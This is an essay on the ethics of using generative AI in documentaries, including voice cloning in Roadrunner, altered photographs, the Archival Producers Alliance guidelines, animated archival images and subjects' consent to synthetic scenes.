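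An "AI-generated" label likewise corrects the audience's belief about the recording but not their belief about the event. The two beliefs are connected, though, because people believe more of what they see if they think a camera recorded it. The philosopher Gregory Currie observed that a photographer who wrongly believes there is a pink elephant in the room will not find one in her photograph, whereas a painter with the same delusion might paint it. A video model is like the painter because it can depict whatever a user requests, whether or not it was ever there.

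### *Roadrunner*

Morgan Neville had tens of thousands of hours of video and audio for his film about Anthony Bourdain, which opened in July 2021. *The Ethics of a Deepfake Anthony Bourdain Voice* (Rosner, 2021) reports that he had a software company clone Bourdain's voice for three lines, totaling forty-five seconds. In one, the artist David Choe starts reading aloud a despairing e-mail from Bourdain, and his voice fades into the cloned voice, according to Rosner's description in Pixel Envy's *‘Roadrunner’ Contains Undisclosed Generated Re-Creations of Anthony Bourdain’s Voice*. Rosner asked Neville how he had found a recording of Bourdain reading his own e-mail.

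Her question is decent evidence of what the scene led people to believe. An experienced journalist found the line improbable and still assumed a recording existed. A critic in The Forward's *The dangerous disrespect of making Anthony Bourdain speak from the dead* had wondered whether someone had reconstructed the voice, and described himself as "duped" when he found out. KQED's *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life. Should It Have?* reports that Neville wanted the cloned lines to blend in with the real recordings so that audiences would never know the difference. Because he knew the recording didn't exist and intended audiences to believe they were hearing one, he deceived them about it even on the traditional definition.

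Neville defended himself by saying, "I wasn't putting words into his mouth," according to The Week's *New Anthony Bourdain documentary controversially uses an 'A.I. model of his voice'*. He was right, and that counts for something, since viewers learned nothing false about what Bourdain had written. But as far as anyone knows, Bourdain never read the e-mail aloud, and the film adds a tone of voice. In Nieman Lab's *Documentary filmmakers publish new AI ethics guidelines. Are news broadcasters next?* (2024), Stephanie Jenkins of the Archival Producers Alliance says such narration can never be authentic to the person because an algorithm determines its emphasis and emotion. In a film about a man who died by suicide, the tone of a despairing message is a good part of what viewers take away from it.

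Carroll had considered a similar case in 1983. In Roberto Rossellini's *The Rise to Power of Louis XIV*, historical figures speak lines from their own memoirs and documents, but at meetings for which there is no evidence. Carroll classed the film as fiction for that reason, even though the words were authentic. Neville invented much less than Rossellini did, since he made up a reading rather than a meeting. But by Carroll's reasoning, who wrote the words still doesn't settle whether the scene is true.

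Simonite reports in *Are These the Hidden Deepfakes in the Anthony Bourdain Movie?* that the makers also compared the clone to conventional editing. The comparison is fairer than it sounds, but it doesn't help them much. If an editor had assembled the same sentence from scraps of Bourdain's real speech, listeners would have been just as wrong to think he had spoken it.

The best defense came from the critic Jason Sheehan, who asked whether the clone was so different from Ken Burns having the actor Sam Waterston read Abraham Lincoln's words. The difference is that nobody who hears Waterston thinks they are hearing Lincoln. Karen Hao, then an editor at MIT Technology Review, told Rosner that documentary audiences don't expect to suddenly hear fake audio, and that using Bourdain's actual words made the line more confusing because it was neither clearly fake nor clearly real. She also thought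 people would start to wonder what else they had wrongly taken for real. The 45 seconds of synthetic speech therefore cast doubt on much of the real audio of Bourdain, and Neville made this worse by declining to identify the other two lines, telling Rosner "you're not going to know".

Even so, Hao wanted people to be somewhat lenient with Neville because the line he crossed hadn't existed before. Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness called it "quite a minor use" of the technology in a genre without fixed norms. Both judgments seem right for 2021. Neville also said that Bourdain's circle had approved, which Bourdain's ex-wife Ottavia Busia disputed. Regardless of who may consent for the dead, their consent doesn't inform the audience about what it is hearing.

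### *What Jennifer Did*

Neville admitted the technique used in *Roadrunner*, so those facts are settled. The facts are less clear for *What Jennifer Did*, a Netflix documentary released in April 2024 about Jennifer Pan, a Canadian woman convicted of arranging a 2010 attack on her parents in which her mother died. In one sequence, a school friend remembers her as bubbly, happy and confident while the film shows photographs of her smiling. The website Futurism pointed out that the photographs had faults typical of AI-generated images, including malformed hands and distorted facial features. The film did not tell viewers that anyone had altered them.

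Jeremy Grimaldi, an executive producer, told the Toronto Star that these were real photographs of Pan. He said that the foreground was exactly her and that the production had changed the background to protect the person who supplied the pictures. He also said that filmmakers commonly use tools such as Photoshop.

Critics could reply that the faults are in the hands and teeth, not the background, but these faults don't prove that someone generated the pictures from nothing. An AI enhancement tool run on a small, poor photograph can also mangle fingers, and whoever ran it might honestly think of the result as the same picture, only sharper. If that happened, Pan did smile at a camera, and viewers were wrong only about how much of the face on screen the camera had captured. If the pictures were wholly synthetic, they illustrated her friend's memory of a happy teenager but gave viewers no evidence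 for it.

Either way, the false belief would have mattered more than the one in *Roadrunner*, because this film invites viewers to work out what kind of person Pan was, and people read character from faces. Protecting a source is a good reason to change a background, but the production could have said so in a caption without identifying anyone. Claudia Milne, head of standards at CBS News, told Nieman Lab that if the network disguised or changed a background, it would tell the audience and explain why.

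### Which false beliefs matter

A false belief is material when learning the truth would change what viewers conclude about the subject, or how sure they are of it. Carroll mentions a film about the Amazon rainforest in which viewers take a tree on screen for a tree in the Amazon. If it really stands in a botanical garden in Brooklyn, their mistake is immaterial unless the film makes some point about that particular tree. By the same test, the photographs of Pan are probably material.

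Friend argues that critics are justified in attacking an inaccuracy in a film, documentary or not, when viewers had good reason to expect accuracy on that point. Nobody complained that Carl Sagan toured the universe in a "Spaceship of the Imagination" in *Cosmos*. But the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson complained about the wrong stars over the sinking ship in *Titanic*, a fictional romance, and James Cameron replaced them. Cameron had been so meticulous about everything else that viewers could reasonably expect the right sky.

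Using real recordings raises the standard of accuracy a film has to meet. Friend notes that *Zero Dark Thirty* opens with real emergency calls from the World Trade Center, which leads audiences to expect accuracy in what follows. *Roadrunner* is built largely from real recordings of Bourdain, so by the same reasoning an undisclosed voice clone is harder to excuse there than in a film that used actors throughout.

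Audiences seem to care both whether they can believe that the content is accurate and whether they can believe that the footage is undistorted. Friend describes an experiment in which Louise Pouliot and Paul Cowen showed people clips from documentaries or fiction films and combined these two beliefs into one measure of perceived realism. Viewers who found a documentary clip more realistic were also more involved in it, while those who found a fiction clip more realistic were less involved. The study used only six clips, and its combined measure can't separate the effects of the two beliefs.

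The PBS rule depends on whether viewers could "reasonably" be confused, and what is reasonable changes over time. Gregory suggested in 2021 that within a couple of years people might be as comfortable with cloned voices as with a narrator reading a letter from the Civil War. Members of the Archival Producers Alliance told KQED that they were already seeing films in which AI voices of dead people read out things the person had written. But audiences got used to actors reading letters because they could hear that the voice was an actor's. They can't get used to clones they don't notice, so a filmmaker who hides the technique can hardly argue that viewers should be used to it by now.

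Some directors deliberately break the audience's expectations. Werner Herzog has declared that film can reach a "poetic, ecstatic truth" only through "fabrication and imagination and stylization", and Rosner thinks Bourdain, who admired Herzog, might have agreed. Herzog's declaration gives people who know his films some warning, but it doesn't help somebody who comes across one on television. In *David Holzman's Diary*, Jim McBride let audiences think they were watching a young man's filmed diary until the closing credits named the actor. The deception was the point of the film, and it misrepresented no real person.

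*The End of Times*, shown at Venice's critics' week in 2026, used AI to rethink family, memory and history. The International Documentary Association's *‘The End of Times’ Filmmakers on AI and Breaking the Audience Contract* (2026) presents this approach as a deliberate breach of the filmmakers' contract with their audience. One still shows a blurry group portrait with a blue frame around each figure, captioned "person" and a number. Viewers can hardly miss that a computer has processed the photograph. Filmmakers can break the contract without deceiving anyone if the audience can see them doing it. If the audience can't, artistic purpose may explain the deception, but any real person in the picture is still affected by what viewers now believe.

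### When a notice comes too late

In its 2023 memo on AI, PBS accepted several kinds of disclosure, including a label low on the screen, a disclaimer at the top of the show or in the closing credits, and supplementary material online. A closing credit comes too late to prevent the false belief. Carroll lists end credits among the ways viewers find out what kind of film they have seen, but those credits usually confirm what viewers already knew when they bought the ticket. With a closing credit for AI, viewers would first learn that some scenes were generated after they had used those scenes to interpret everything else.

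Viewers who do read a general credit are much like Neville's audience: they know that something was synthetic but not which scenes. A general notice at the start at least warns people before they mistake a synthetic scene for a real one, but it doesn't identify the scenes either, and it may make viewers suspicious of genuine footage.

The notice has to come before viewers judge someone based on the false belief. Almost any time would do for the sailor's cap, but a scene in which a real person behaves badly needs the notice during the scene or immediately before it. The notice doesn't have to be a caption. Gregory praised the slight shimmer that David France left around the altered faces in *Welcome to Chechnya*, calling it "creative signalling", and pointed out that Ken Burns doesn't write "reconstruction" under every photograph he animates. However, a shimmer works only if viewers know what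 it means.

Disclosing a synthetic scene late can be defensible if the filmmaker returns to it within the film, shows how it was made, and gives viewers a chance to reconsider it, but a line of small type in the closing credits is not enough.

### Three versions of Maria's scene

Suppose first that the director broadcasts the generated quarrel between Maria and her brother without a label. Many families owned a video camera in 2009, and both faces are right, so a reasonable viewer could take the scene for a home video. If the director intends this mistake, or sees that viewers will make it and keeps quiet, she deceives them about whether the scene is a real recording. Other viewers may notice that the camera angles are too good for a home video and conclude that the siblings acted out the quarrel themselves. That conclusion would be worse for the brother, because it implies that he accepted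 Maria's version and agreed to perform it.

The belief about the event is harder to assess. If the director sincerely trusts Maria, and Maria has misremembered who shouted first, the scene misleads viewers through an honest error. But Maria never told anyone where her brother's hands were. The model generated their position, and the director has no more idea whether that position is correct than Michael had about the bridge. By presenting the footage as what happened, the director vouches for details that nobody on the production believes.

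If the film discloses the synthetic scene only in the closing credits, viewers watch the rest of it believing they have seen real footage of the brother losing his temper. Some will read the credit and realize they haven't, but they may well keep their opinion of him, since the credit doesn't tell them that the scene is based on his sister's word. If the director chose the credits because a caption would have spoiled the illusion, she also intended to deceive viewers until the credits appeared.

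An on-screen label reading "AI-generated" tells viewers who notice and understand it that the footage is not a real recording, and experiments can measure how many do. It doesn't tell them whether the event happened as shown, just as the word "reenactment" didn't for the patrol boat. A better label would read "AI-generated from Maria's account. Her brother remembers it differently." That takes a few seconds to read and tells viewers whose version they are watching. It still doesn't tell them that the movements of the brother's hands and the look on his face were made up, and no caption could list every invented gesture. The director would have to address those in the picture itself, by keeping his face out of the frame or by staying on Maria while she tells the story.

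## Whether generated footage of the actual person is a reenactment

The case for treating generated footage as one more kind of reenactment has four steps.

1. A reenactment is acceptable if the event happened, the scene is as accurate as the sources allow, and the makers identify it as a reenactment.
2. Generated footage of a consenting subject can meet all three conditions.
3. No other difference between generated footage and a staged scene matters.
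4. So generated footage of a consenting subject is acceptable on the same terms as a staged scene.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and PBS has more or less adopted it by extending its re-creation clause to AI-generated content. In the invented example, the director would say that the quarrel took place, the script follows Maria's memory of it, and viewers will know from a caption what they are watching. She would argue that if she could stage the quarrel with an actress, she could also stage it with Maria's own face. The argument doesn't cover the brother, who hasn't agreed to anything.

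### Whether three conditions are enough

Broadcasters' rules contain more than three conditions. PBS also wants a re-creation to be necessary or desirable for informing the audience. GBH tells *Frontline* producers to avoid computer-generated images that viewers could mistake for real ones, even if the images are labeled.

The BBC's guidance on generative AI, which preceded its 2025 Editorial Guidelines, was stricter still when it first appeared. Broadcast's *The BBC has set out new rules for applying AI to shows* reports that the guidance barred producers from using generative AI to create content for news or current-affairs stories. Any use in other programs needed a good reason, such as helping audiences understand something. Producers always had to make the use of AI clear, including for face-swapping and similar techniques. According to Broadcast, the guidance also gave them a formula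 for deciding about disclosure.

Broadcast explains the restriction on news and factual research by saying that AI tools draw on internet sources, some of them inaccurate. That is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot for facts such as the date of a battle, but it applies less to a scene scripted from a witness's account, where the model supplies only the pictures. A better reason for the restriction is that news viewers use pictures to check what the reporter tells them, which they can't do with a generated picture.

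So the first premise is plausible for history programs and biographies but doubtful for news. A generated scene that PBS would accept in a biography might be unacceptable in a BBC current-affairs film about the same person, even if the producers labeled it clearly.

### What the model invents

Maria's director has a source for the words of the quarrel but not for the gestures and setting that the model fills in. If the accuracy condition required a source for every visible detail, generated footage would fail it.

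But every reenactment would fail it too. An actress playing Maria also tilts her head, and an artist working from an affidavit has to draw postures the affidavit doesn't describe. PBS asks only for as much accuracy as possible.

A scene can therefore include invented details and still be a reenactment, but it matters who invents them. An actress has read the script, may have met Maria, and can stop to ask whether Maria would have stepped back at that point. A video model generates the movement without that check. According to the Archival Producers Alliance's *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* (2024), generated materials have "perceived authority, yet no accountability of authorship".

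The director could answer that choosing is also a kind of authorship. She might generate thirty versions of the quarrel, reject twenty-nine, and take responsibility for the one she keeps. That would answer much of the complaint if she checked every version against Maria's account. But I suspect most directors would keep the version that looked most convincing, even though looking convincing isn't evidence of how the two people stood in 2009.

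Models also tend to repeat their mistakes. The Alliance warns that they encode every bias of their training data, and that they learn from an incomplete historical record because most physical archives haven't been digitized. A miscast actor spoils only one film, but if dozens of documentaries rely on the same few video models, one model's inaccurate depiction of a 1940s courtroom could appear in all of them.

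How much a model invents depends on the technique. For the documentary *On Top*, the director Haley Watson wanted her subject, Jaime, to read from old diaries, but Jaime's voice had changed since they transitioned and began taking hormones. Squire (2026), in *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance*, describes how Watson used a tool from the company ElevenLabs to rebuild the earlier voice from old audio clips. Jaime then recorded the entries, and the tool applied the inflections of that reading to the rebuilt voice. Because Jaime both wrote and performed the words, about the only invented element is the delivery, which may differ from how Jaime would have read them at the time. A hired voice actor would have had to guess at far more.

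Maria's director could use the same method by having Maria act out her side of the quarrel on camera, then using software to give her the face she had in 2009. Her gestures would come from her own memory, and she could vouch for them. The second premise is true of footage like this. It is much more doubtful for a scene generated from a written description. Such a scene contains details that nobody can vouch for, and it is accurate enough only if those details don't affect what viewers conclude about anyone.

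### What a recording has that other pictures lack

Knowing what makes a recording special helps in judging whether any other difference matters. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in *Transparent Pictures* (1984) that photographs are "transparent", meaning that people who look at a photograph of a dead great-grandmother literally see her, much as they would in a mirror. If she had frowned instead of smiling, the photograph would have shown a frown, whatever the photographer believed about her mood. A painted portrait also varies with its subject, but only through the painter's beliefs, so a frown the painter didn't notice won't be in the portrait.

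Walton needed a second condition, because a machine could scan a scene and print a description that nobody's beliefs had affected, yet reading it wouldn't count as seeing the scene. His solution, in a passage quoted in *AI can't let me see Karl Marx* (2022), compares the mistakes people make when reading with those they make when looking. Readers easily confuse a house with a horse or a hearse, because the words are alike. People looking at a photograph, or at the world, are more likely to confuse a house with some other building. Edwin Martin raised the related difficulty that seismograms and footprints are produced as mechanically as photographs, but nobody sees an earthquake through a seismogram. Walton replied to Martin in *Looking Again through Photographs*.

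Many philosophers don't accept that anyone literally sees the great-grandmother. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll objected that seeing something involves being able to tell where it is relative to oneself, which a photograph doesn't normally allow. Cohen and Meskin also reject Walton's thesis in *Photographs Are Not Transparent*, but in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* they try to explain why photographs have a special standing as sources of knowledge. Documentary ethics needs only the weaker idea that what a camera records depends on what was in front of it.

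A generated image is partly independent of its maker's beliefs, which makes it more like a photograph than a painting in that respect. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, points out that the image can resemble the person named in the prompt whatever the user believes that person looks like. Someone who thinks Karl Marx was clean-shaven and types his name will probably still get a picture of him with a beard.

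A generated clip of Maria's brother depends on his face, through the reference photographs, but it doesn't depend in the same way on what he did in 2009. If he had a scar on his chin, the figure in the clip would probably have one too. But if he had backed away from Maria that evening and she remembered him coming closer, the clip would show him coming closer. Viewers get fairly reliable information about his face and unreliable information about his conduct in the same frame, and they can't tell which is which.

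Currie's idea of a trace clarifies the contrast with actors. Photographs, footprints and death masks are traces because the objects themselves caused the impressions. As *Identifying Documentary; Against the Trace Account* explains, Currie distinguishes what an image is *of* from what it is *about*. The images in *Casablanca* are of Humphrey Bogart but about the character Rick Blaine. Footage of a staged quarrel is likewise of an actress but about Maria. If Maria plays herself, it is of Maria today and about Maria in 2009. A scene generated from a prompt is about Maria and looks as if it were of her, but it isn't of anyone. Currie concedes that someone could stage a crime, photograph it and fool people with the picture. Even so, the staged scene would have taken place in front of the camera, unlike a fully generated one.

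None of this refutes the third premise yet, because a scene with actors isn't a trace of the 2009 quarrel either. The staged scene and the generated scene are both about as reliable as Maria's memory as evidence of what happened in that kitchen, and viewers who know what they are watching can treat them the same way. Walton and Currie explain why it is bad to mistake a generated scene for a recording, so whether generated footage deserves different treatment depends on how easily viewers will make that mistake.

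### The missing sign of staging

When actors play the people in a reenactment, viewers are unlikely to mistake it for real footage. If they have just watched an interview with Maria and then see a different woman shouting in the kitchen, they know the scene was staged, even if they missed the caption. Generated footage with Maria's own face removes that clue.

Defenders can reply that documentary makers have long let subjects play themselves, as Robert Flaherty did in the 1920s and Werner Herzog did with Dieter Dengler, so those reenactments also had no actor to show viewers that a scene was staged.

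This precedent is real but supports less than it seems to. Dengler was visibly decades older than when he escaped, so viewers could tell they weren't watching the original events, whereas a video model can make Maria look exactly as she did in 2009. Flaherty's subjects looked no older when they repeated a movement, but they really did make it twice, so viewers who took the second time for the first were hardly mistaken. Subjects on a set can also object that a gesture is wrong before the camera records it, unless they are as powerless as the Romanian bank robbers were.

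A closer precedent is the faked courier's journey in *The Connection*. The courier had the same face and looked about the same age in both halves, and viewers could not see where the footage had been joined. When the picture contains no sign of staging, viewers depend on the makers to disclose it.

A scene with actors therefore has two safeguards, the label and the unfamiliar face, and if one fails the other will often still work. A photorealistic scene with the subject's own face has only the label, which viewers may miss because they are looking at their phones or because they see the scene later in a clip without it. This difference matters, so the third premise is false as it stands.

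Generated footage can still be acceptable, but "the same terms" are too weak for it. A caption for the first few seconds may be enough for a scene with actors, but a photorealistic generated scene needs a label for as long as it lasts. Alternatively, the filmmaker can restore the second safeguard by stylizing the scene, as the makers of *The Blinding of Isaac Woodard* did when they changed a drawing that looked too much like a photograph.

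### The Archival Producers Alliance guidelines

The Alliance's guidelines are the most thorough attempt so far to apply the ethics of reenactment to generated footage. They were released on 13 September 2024, according to Video Consortium, a filmmakers' organization that endorsed them. Under the guidelines, filmmakers should give image generation "the same care for accuracy and sensitivity" as they would a traditional re-creation. The guidelines also contain several demands that reenactment rules don't.

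The first is to look for primary sources, meaning recordings and documents from the time of the events. Before simulating a real person, filmmakers should consider whether they have made a reasonable search for genuine material showing the person at that place and time. The Alliance acknowledges that archives aren't neutral, but argues that researchers can find out who took a photograph and why, and then debate its bias, which they can't do with an image that a model assembled from unknown sources. The brother's side of Maria's story might survive in a letter or a voicemail, but a director who can generate the scene in an afternoon has less reason to look for it.

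The Alliance wants everyone on a production to know which material is synthetic, and suggests putting a temporary watermark on generated clips during editing. In an interview with Howzell (2024), in *Archival Producers Alliance*, the co-director Stephanie Jenkins said that a film may take five or ten years, often with the director, editors and archival producers in different places. An editor who joins in the fourth year could easily mistake an unmarked placeholder for archival material.

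The permanent record is a cue sheet, modeled on the lists that productions already keep for music and archive footage. For each generated element, it should record:

- the prompts, the software version with its terms and conditions, and the date of creation
- any reference material, such as a photograph or voice recording, and its copyright status
- a description of the element and the timecodes where it appears

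The Alliance presents cue sheets mainly as a way to document where material came from, but they could also help identify invented detail. If the brother raises his hand in Maria's scene and the prompt doesn't mention it, the cue sheet shows that nobody asked for the gesture. An editor or lawyer could go through the scene this way and list what the model added. Audiences never see the cue sheet, so it can't replace a label.

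The Alliance suggests disclosing generated material to audiences through captions, narration, a unique frame, a different aspect ratio or a change of color. Rachel Antell, another co-director, told Howzell that filmmakers "were not going to be excited" about stamping an AI watermark on their images, so the group borrowed from the ways they already signal reenactments. These visual cues work only if viewers know what they mean. Antell acknowledged a similar problem with the term "generative AI", asking how anyone can know what it means to people. The guidelines also advise against relying only on a notice at the start or end, because people excerpt films and tune in late. They recommend that the closing credits also list the generated material, the software and the person who wrote the prompts.

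The Alliance asks for extra diligence when filmmakers make a real person appear to say or do something that person didn't, when they alter or create footage of a real event or place, and when they generate a realistic historical scene "that did not actually occur". The last is surprising because PBS's re-creation clause covers only events that did occur, so the Alliance is more permissive here than the rule it is extending. It probably had speculative scenes in mind, and it asks for clarity about them, but a filmmaker could read the passage as permission to invent an event and label it.

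Squire reports that the Archival Producers Alliance's companion *GenAI Best Practices Tool Kit* covers how to track synthetic material and list it in credits. Jenkins recommends marking generated images even in pitch decks and the short promotional reels that filmmakers show to funders, with a note that the images can't go into the finished film. All of this is voluntary, though Antell told Howzell that at least one news network was already referring its producers to the guidelines.

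### Why low cost might make the risk greater

The Alliance doesn't explain why quick, cheap production should make generated scenes riskier than traditional re-creations. One objection is that a scene's price doesn't affect whether it misleads anyone. A cheap scene that is accurate and well labeled is better than an expensive one that is neither, and *Mighty Times* misled viewers about its footage despite its elaborate staging.

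The claim makes more sense when applied to the whole practice. Staging a scene has always been expensive enough that directors had to ask whether they needed it. It also involves actors, a crew and usually a researcher, any of whom might notice that something is wrong. An editor can generate a scene alone, overnight, without persuading anybody. As a result, there will be more scenes, fewer people will check each one, and more of them will circulate outside their original films. Editors and commissioners will now have to enforce PBS's condition that a re-creation be necessary or desirable, because budgets will no longer limit how many scenes get made.

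Low cost has advantages too. The Alliance's directors, writing for PBS, accept that filmmakers have good reasons to generate media, such as telling the stories of people missing from history. Many of those films would never have had a budget for period sets. Cheap generation could also make some films fairer. Maria's director could stage conflicting versions of events, as Errol Morris did in *The Thin Blue Line*. Generating the quarrel once from Maria's account and once from her brother's, if he agreed, would cost almost nothing. Viewers who saw both would be unlikely to mistake either for a recording.

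### *14th* and the limits of restoration

The Alliance's guidelines don't apply to retouching, restoration or increasing a picture's resolution, but it can be hard to say where those end. One example is Ava DuVernay's *14th*, released on Netflix on 4 December 2026. The film is about the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1868 to establish the rights of formerly enslaved people. In its first half, DuVernay animates black-and-white photographs of African American daily life during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War (Sight and Sound, *14th review*, 2026). The people in them begin to blink and smile (Piwoński, *Kolejny głośny film z problemami po ujawnieniu użycia AI*, 2026).

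DuVernay, quoted by The A.V. Club, said in her defense that her team didn't use AI "to fabricate a person", make an avatar, or imitate someone's voice saying something they never said. They animated public-domain photographs. At the New York Film Festival, she compared the result to the stereoscope, an old viewing device that makes pairs of photographs look three-dimensional.

The comparison fits only part of what she did. The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay's follow-up constitutional documentary 14th is a slop-ridden mess* (2026) distinguishes stills with an odd stereoscopic quality from those whose subjects move in a loop, like a GIF. A stereoscope combines two photographs taken from slightly different positions, so the depth comes from real recordings. Software that adds depth to a single photograph has to guess the distances and whatever was hidden behind a sitter's shoulder. Those guesses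 affect the space around the people but don't make them appear to do anything. Adding depth this way is much closer to restoration than to synthetic depiction.

Blinking and smiling are on the other side of the line because no device recorded those movements, even though the faces are authentic. DuVernay is right that she didn't fabricate a person, but the software did fabricate the person's movements. The photographs' public domain status determines who may copy them and has no bearing on whether anyone in them smiled.

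The Alliance's guidelines give almost exactly this example, warning that animating a photograph could imply that a film camera was at the event. The danger is fairly small for Reconstruction, because movie cameras didn't exist yet and many viewers know it, but it would be greater with photographs from the 1930s.

Viewers are more likely to be misled about the people in the photograph. Everybody blinks, so an added blink implies nothing false about the sitters, but an added smile suggests a mood. Sitters in nineteenth-century portraits rarely smiled, and a viewer might learn something from the grave expression of a Black family photographed a few years after emancipation. If the software adds a smile, it replaces that expression with a model's estimate of what faces usually do next.

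Most of the critics' objections have little to do with deception. Searles (2026), in *14th review*, thinks the animation serves no real narrative purpose and shows no respect for "the unique lives captured in those images". Abiba Coulibaly, reviewing the film for Sight and Sound, found the photographs already haunting and called bringing them to life "questionable". Adlakha (2026), in *‘14th’ Review*, finds that manipulating archival images casts doubt on the film's artistic aims. Monica Castillo argued in The A.V. Club that DuVernay could have accepted the photographs as the lasting record, and that the film talks down to its audience by insisting on movement.

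These objections are more than matters of taste, because they bear on a condition the four-step argument leaves out: whether the scene is necessary or desirable to inform the audience. Viewers learn nothing about the amendment or the sitters from an invented smile. DuVernay's aim of bringing people closer to the period is legitimate in a film about citizenship, but the evidence she gives that it worked is what people have told her, and the critics felt the opposite.

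A filmmaker who still wants to animate photographs could show each unaltered photograph for a few seconds before it moves and again afterwards. Viewers would then know which expression the person actually had.

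## What a subject's consent covers

Filmmakers have obligations to their viewers and to the people they depict, and they usually try to meet their obligations to the people they depict by asking permission. In the invented example, Maria consented before the quarrel was generated. She agreed to several things at once and had probably thought about only one or two of them.

A subject can give or refuse permission for each of these separately:

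- **Filming.** A camera records her interview and whatever else she does in front of it.
- **Capture for a model.** The production collects pictures and recordings from which software can make new footage of her, sometimes from material she gave for another purpose.
- **Particular words and acts.** The figure with her face will speak these lines and slam that door.
- **Context.** The scene may run next to a psychologist's commentary or her brother's denial, and either would change what viewers make of her.
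- **Later reuse.** The production may want the scene for a trailer or a sequel, or may want to keep the model.
- **Withdrawal.** She can change her mind up to some agreed point, and the production will then delete some agreed list of things.

Agreeing to one of these doesn't imply agreeing to the rest. Maria might be glad to hear a clone of her voice read her 2009 diary but horrified to hear it say a line that a scriptwriter wrote.

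### What an ordinary release leaves open

Subjects normally give permission by signing a release. A typical form lets the producer record the person, edit the material freely, and use the person's name, voice and likeness in any medium, anywhere, forever. Producers reasonably want such broad terms, since few broadcasters would buy a film that any participant could withdraw a week before it aired.

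An editor working with recordings can cut them unfairly, but has to choose among things the subject did. A subject who doesn't want to be seen shouting can keep her voice down or ask the crew to leave. Once the production has a model of her face and voice, her conduct no longer limits what the footage can show. Read literally, a release that let an editor choose from ten hours of interview would also let someone else write new statements for her.

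Ethically, a person who signed a consent form before she had heard of voice cloning didn't agree to have her voice cloned, however broad the wording. Lawyers can still argue about whether "likeness" in an old form legally covers a voice clone.

Releases handle later reuse badly even without AI. Margie Ratliff took part in the true-crime documentary *The Staircase*, which led to two sequels and then an HBO drama in which Sophie Turner played her. Rough Cut's *The Ethics of Exposure* (2024) treats her ordeal as evidence of the hidden risks of participant consent forms. A producer with an AI model trained on the original footage could use Ratliff's own face instead of hiring an actress.

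Good relations between filmmaker and subject don't solve this either. The anthropologist Stout (2019) collaborated with Cuban sex workers on videos, and other people then circulated the images outside Cuba without authorization. An agreement about reuse binds only the people who sign it. This is a reason to decide whether a synthetic scene should exist before making it, because the subject can't withdraw it once it circulates.

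### Consent as a negotiation

Doubts about releases are much older than generative AI. The film scholar Calvin Pryluck wrote *Ultimately We Are All Outsiders* (1976) when light cameras had recently let crews film parts of people's lives that documentaries had rarely shown. The Maysles brothers, for instance, approached householders at home for *Salesman*, and critics doubted that those people knew enough to consent. Pryluck argued that consent is flawed if the filmmaker gets it by pressure or by leaving out facts that might have changed the answer. The title refers to an imbalance after filming, when the crew can go home but the subjects have to go on living where they are.

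Twenty years later, in *Whose Life Is It Anyway?*, Pryluck thought the problem was harder. Getting valid consent, he wrote, is a negotiation "where power counts". Some subjects can refuse to appear unless the director drops a scene, and some directors make the opposite threat. One prominent filmmaker told him that he asked for written consent only after showing people the finished film. When Pryluck asked what happened if they refused, the filmmaker grinned and said he got the signature one way or another.

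Pryluck illustrates missing information with a woman in *Roger & Me* who breeds rabbits "as pets or for meat". The film makes her slightly comic. He asks whether she understood that it could portray her this way, and whether the filmmaker had to warn her for her consent to be fully informed.

The rabbit breeder at least knew what she had said to the camera. Not even the director knows what the subject of a generated scene will appear to do until the model has produced it. Maria therefore can't give informed consent until she has seen the scene, even with a full explanation beforehand.

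If a subject consents only after viewing the scene, the filmmakers have already spent money and want a yes, which is the weakness the grinning filmmaker exploited. The low cost of generation helps the subject here, because a refusal wastes an afternoon at a computer instead of a day with actors. A fair arrangement would therefore have two stages. Maria would first agree to let the director try, then approve or reject the result, with a written promise that the rest of the film doesn't depend on her answer. The agreement should also set a date for deleting the model, because otherwise the production could use it to make any number of scenes beyond the one she approved.

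### Two claims, one waiver

A subject's consent to a synthetic scene waives only the duties that the filmmaker owes the subject, such as the duty not to use the subject's face and voice to give a false picture of them. The filmmaker also owes the audience a duty not to deceive it. The subject can't waive that duty, because people can release others only from duties owed to themselves. Similarly, if a witness lets a lawyer improve her statement, she may have no complaint against the lawyer, but the jury does.

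This is why the argument over who had approved the cloned voice in *Roadrunner* couldn't settle whether the film deceived its listeners. Conversely, an "AI-generated" label may satisfy the audience's claim but do very little for Maria's brother, who still appears on screen as a bully.

Subjects also seem to have some claim to control the use of their face and voice, apart from any claim to accuracy. If a film contains an accurate, clearly labeled avatar of a man who detests the idea of avatars, it doesn't misrepresent him or deceive anyone, yet many people would say he has a grievance. Consent waives this claim too. But it is weaker than the claim to accuracy, because journalists have to be able to depict powerful people who don't want to be depicted.

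The two claims also aren't fully independent. Viewers who see Maria's face in a scene may assume that she took part in it or approved it. If she did neither, the film should correct that assumption. If she had a veto over every frame, that is also useful for viewers to know. Consent can't replace disclosure, and sometimes a film should also disclose whether the subject consented.

### Authority over one's own life

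This may seem too hard on Maria, who, unlike the broadcaster, was in the kitchen in 2009. Documentary subjects have often had little say in how strangers portrayed them, and a filmmaker who gives one of them control is correcting that injustice. If she has watched the scene and recognizes it as her life, an outsider who insists on qualifying it seems to be calling her a liar.

The subject decides whether to tell the story, and nobody is better placed to report what the quarrel with her brother felt like. Only she could judge whether an animation of him looming nine feet tall over the kitchen table captured that feeling. But she is just a witness to where he actually stood, probably sincere but with an interest in the answer, and her agreement can't make his position in the frame correct. A caption can attribute the scene to her account without insulting her.

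Giving a subject the final say also carries a risk, because people tend to approve flattering versions of themselves. Adam Bhala Lough directed *The Carter*, a 2008 documentary about the rapper Lil Wayne. He told anlen and Cizek, in *The Synthesis*, a monthly column on AI and documentary, that almost no musicians now give filmmakers access without having full control over the material. He added that celebrities increasingly approach directors themselves, but on the same condition. This is one director's impression, and he attributes much of the change to his own film, but subjects clearly have an incentive to control how they are portrayed.

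A subject who has control over recorded footage can only remove scenes she dislikes, but with generated footage she can have them replaced with ones she prefers. If the director shows Maria several versions of the quarrel, she will probably prefer one in which she keeps her temper, and she may honestly remember the quarrel that way. Her approval would then show only that she finds the scene acceptable. Her approval would be much better evidence of accuracy if the scene made her look bad.

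Directors have agendas too, so leaving every decision to them isn't neutral. Pryluck wrote that the filmmaker and the subject each have their own version of events, that the subject's community and the sponsor may have others, and that no single version is bound to reach the screen. The practical answer is to let Maria approve how the film portrays her and to tell viewers that she did.

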